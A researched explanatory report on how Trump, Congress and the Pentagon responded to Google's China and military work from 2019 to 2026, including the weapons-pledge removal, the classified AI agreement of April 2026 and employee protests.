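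On 24 July, eight days after the tweet, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told CNBC that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and were not aware of any work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Hendel (2019), in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*, reported that Pichai had been at the White House two days before.

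Lambe's *Mnuchin Pretty Much Put Trump's Investigation of Google 'Treason' to Rest* quotes Mnuchin's fuller remarks, which suggest what the diligence consisted of. Mnuchin said that he and Trump had had "very direct discussions" with Pichai, and that "they assured us" Google was doing only "some very minimal open source work". He cited no documents, intelligence or findings by any agency, and largely repeated Google's own denial. His statement is still some evidence in Google's favor, because Trump had publicly promised to investigate and had good reason to announce any proof his officials found.

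Later accounts made the review sound firmer. Su (2019), in *The question of ‘patriotism’ in U.S.-China tech collaboration*, wrote that Mnuchin and Trump had found no evidence of Google working with the Chinese government or military. Mnuchin's quoted words were narrower. They concerned work with the government that raised concerns and did not mention the military. Trump left the matter open, tweeting on 26 July that "There may or may not be National Security concerns" and promising to find out if there was a problem, according to The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019).

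### What became of the Beijing centre

Google closed the centre two years after announcing it, so probably in late 2019. It disclosed the closure in an undated note and gave no reason. The timing makes pressure from Washington an obvious possible reason, but Google has not confirmed it.

Google's rivals stayed in China longer. Amazon still employed more than 10,000 people there in 2022. IBM cut more than 1,000 research and development jobs in China in 2023, Microsoft offered to move hundreds of cloud and AI staff abroad in 2024, and Amazon's cloud business closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in 2025, according to The Decoder. By then, American export controls on chips and cloud services had made it harder for Chinese researchers to work with foreign partners. If such research centres did help the PLA, the help continued for years after Google closed the one that critics complained about most.

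## How did Trump, Google and Congress respond, and what changed afterwards?

On 16 March 2019, two days after the Senate hearing and four months before his July promise to "take a look", President Trump tweeted that Google was "helping China and their military, but not the U.S.", the Associated Press reported. He left out the word "indirectly", which Dunford and Hawley had both used. His claim that Google was not helping the U.S. was wrong. Patrick Shanahan had twice corrected Hawley for saying that Google refused to work with the Pentagon, and Google was probably still under contract for Project Maven that week.

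### Pichai's meetings in Washington

Google asked to meet Dunford, and Sundar Pichai went to the Pentagon on 27 March. The fullest public account of what Dunford told him is a statement by Dunford's spokesman, Colonel Patrick Ryder, quoted in *Trump discusses China, 'political fairness' with Google CEO* (Beech, Shepardson and Ali, 2019). Ryder said Dunford had raised concerns about American technology firms working in China and about "intellectual property being indirectly shared with the Chinese military".

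Ryder's statement was milder than Dunford's testimony two weeks earlier, which had settled on "more of a direct benefit". Ryder spoke of American firms in general and went back to the word "indirectly". He did not say how Pichai had answered. Neither side announced that Google would change its work in China or take on new work for the military.

Pichai and Trump met the same day, although the president's daily schedule did not list the meeting (Newcomb, 2019, *Trump Tweets About His Off-the-Book Meeting With Google’s CEO*). Trump tweeted afterwards that Pichai had stated strongly that he was "totally committed to the U.S. Military, not the Chinese Military". He also wrote that they had discussed "political fairness" and that the meeting had "ended very well!"

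Google described the conversation differently. Its spokesperson said Pichai and Trump had discussed investment in American workers, new technologies and Google's "ongoing commitment" to working with the government. They repeated that Google was not working with the Chinese military, and listed cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare among the company's projects with the Pentagon.

The two accounts are compatible, but Trump's makes Pichai sound far more committed. Helping the Pentagon with recruiting and healthcare does not make a company "totally committed" to the military in any ordinary sense, and the word "ongoing" suggests that Google was describing work it already did. Google neither repeated nor disputed Trump's phrase, and it had little to gain from correcting a president who had just stopped attacking it. Google's account also left out political fairness, a sensitive subject because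 Trump had accused YouTube, Facebook and Twitter the week before of favouring his Democratic opponents. Trump was repeating the China accusation by July.

### Hawley's public letter

On 28 March, after Pichai had met privately with Dunford and the president, Senator Hawley published a letter telling him that he should "now meet with the American people" by explaining in public what Google did in China (Office of Senator Hawley, *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google*, 2019).

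Hawley cited the Beijing AI centre, Dragonfly, China's detention of Uyghurs, and a letter in which 1,400 Google employees had complained that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. He also quoted Dunford's remark at the Atlantic Council about Communist Party cells. But he misreported the hearing, saying Dunford had told the senators that Google's dealings with Chinese companies might "directly threaten the United States". Dunford had named no Chinese company and had spoken of a benefit to China's military.

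The letter had little force because Hawley set no deadline and did not threaten a subpoena or a bill. A Google executive gave him a public answer of sorts at the Senate hearing in July.

### Walker and Jack Shanahan share a stage

Google made its most direct reply to the criticism on 5 November 2019, at a Washington conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. Kent Walker appeared for Google alongside Jack Shanahan. The setting was friendly, since the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former Google chief executive who still advised its parent company. VentureBeat noted that Schmidt had been among those who recommended creating Maven.

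Walker said he wanted to "set the record straight". According to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, he said leaving Maven was a decision about "a discrete contract", made so that Google could "press the reset button" while it wrote its AI Principles, and not a statement about its willingness to work with the Pentagon. He listed current work on cybersecurity, healthcare, tools for spotting deepfake videos, and research with DARPA on making AI more robust. Some of this work was with the JAIC, Jack Shanahan's office.

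The list supports Walker's claim that Google had not cut ties with the Pentagon, but those ties were limited, as none of the work resembled searching drone video for objects. Besides giving up Maven, Google had declined to bid on JEDI, also partly on principle.

Walker told the audience that Google limited itself in China to "advertising and work supporting an open source platform", Roll Call reported. He said Google had learned to be careful after losing intellectual property in a 2010 cyberattack from China, and that many of its peers had significant AI operations there. His description did not obviously cover Google's Beijing AI centre, which may already have been winding down by then.

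Jack Shanahan praised Google's staff, from senior leaders to engineers, and said Maven had received "products we were very pleased with". He blamed the rupture on poor transparency by both the Pentagon and Google, which he said let "wild stories" about the project spread and left some of the engineers who worked on it feeling ostracised by colleagues. He called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine" and was glad it had happened before a war in which the Pentagon needed the help.

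He had a point about secrecy, which the Maven contract's limits on press releases had reinforced. But openness would not have won over everyone, because many protesters objected to the work itself. Jack Shanahan conceded that some people "just don't like what we're doing".

### Cloud contracts and the end of the weapons pledge

Google's return to large defence contracts began with cloud computing. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and divided its successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, among several companies. Google won a share of this contract, worth up to $9 billion in all, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon’s New AI Deal with Google*. Google had wanted a divided contract in 2018, so it did not have to reverse its position to take part.

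Google made the larger policy change on 4 February 2025, when it removed from its AI Principles the promises not to build weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Google cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The revised principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights.

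Hassabis has since maintained that the principles "haven't changed". Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in 2026, disputes this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He argues that a principle has to rule something out in advance, whereas Google now appears to decide case by case whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner is a committed critic, but the wording of the principles supports his argument. In 2018 Google already weighed benefits against harms for risky technology in general, but it banned weapons separately. Without the ban, a weapons project can pass if Google judges its benefits large enough.

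In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, under contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). That ceiling is more than ten times the $15 million that Google's sales team had expected from the first Maven deal.

For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of records on these contracts through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". In its own announcement, Google had said more vaguely that it would help the Pentagon "address defense challenges".

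In December 2025 Google's Gemini models became the first on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal that offers commercial AI to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By 1 May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used the portal, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in June. That figure is more likely the total number of people who had ever used the portal, since the Pentagon's own total was only slightly lower six weeks earlier.

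### The classified agreement of April 2026

GenAI.mil handles unclassified material, much of it office work. On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract so that the Pentagon could also use its AI on classified networks. These networks carry work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Four days later the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with such agreements.

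The terms, which The Information first reported, allow use of the AI for "any lawful government purpose". Google and the Pentagon agreed that it "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance unless people exercise proper oversight and control. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

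Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that the contract's "should not" creates no enforceable duty, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. Google says it remains committed to the consensus against such uses, and that providing access to its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security.

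Google still exercises some discretion over military work. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, even though its entry had been successful. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Turner credits Google for this but argues that such a review works only when Google knows what a project is for. The purpose of a drone swarm contest is clear from the start, but reviewers have much less to examine when Google supplies a general-purpose model for a classified network, because the Pentagon need not tell Google how it uses the model.

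Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that lawmakers were far from passing limits on military AI. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about possible misuse of AI from Google and seven other companies, and about how little Congress and the public knew of its use (Office of Senator Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). When Hawley wrote to Google in 2019, his concern was that it was doing too little for the Pentagon.

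### Employees object again

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Pichai to reject all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the deal anyway and did not announce it to its staff, who found out from news stories. Jack Shanahan had called transparency perhaps the biggest lesson of Maven, but the closest Google came to announcing this deal was a note in an internal newsletter, in which Walker supported the "lawful use of AI" without mentioning a contract.

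The employees had less leverage than in 2018, when about 4,000 signed the letter against Maven. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons: layoffs had made workers easier to replace, Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that earlier protesters used to organise, and its managers could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. In a memo, the managers told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

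Some employees used other methods. Turner tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence against the deal, and wrote 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight rules. Hassabis passed these to his policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated them. Dean left Google by August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that 98 percent of the DeepMind union members who voted backed a bid to gain recognition and end military use of Google's AI.

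The resignations have continued. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June over the contracts. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight of military work was not meaningful. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and gives staff ways to raise concerns. It has kept the agreement. Google now has competition on GenAI.mil, since the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August.

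### Did the 2019 criticism bring Google back?

The criticism clearly led to the meetings of March 2019. Google asked to see Dunford within two weeks of his testimony, and Pichai planned to address what he had said, according to a Bloomberg report that Newcomb cited. Hawley also based his letter on the criticism.

The case that the criticism brought Google back to defence work is much weaker. In June 2018, nine months before the hearing, Google had promised to look for military work, and the projects it listed in March 2019 fell within areas it had named in 2018. It joined the Pentagon's cloud programme after the Pentagon changed how it divided the work. The reason Google gave in 2025, competition over AI, resembles Dunford's argument that American companies should help their own country compete. But six years had passed, many others had made the same argument, and Google's rivals were by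 then seeking military contracts too.

When Google signed the classified agreement, it faced pressures far more immediate than a Senate hearing in 2019, though they do not prove why it signed. According to Turner, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days from 9 January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" terms, and Google signed with ten weeks left. Turner had warned colleagues that Google was likely to give in because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases.

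The Maven exit itself had a longer effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026, in a passage that Turner quotes, the New York Times reported that some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, and they feared it might "bow out again". The passage does not mention Google's work in China.

Anthropic faced much harsher pressure in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon than Google had in 2019. Anthropic was already supplying its Claude models but insisted on contractual limits on their use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk" and ordered personnel to remove its products, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A federal judge ruled against the government in August, but an appeals court had refused in April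 to lift a designation made under a different law. In 2019, officials had criticized Google in testimony and tweets and promised an investigation, but the Pentagon kept doing business with it.
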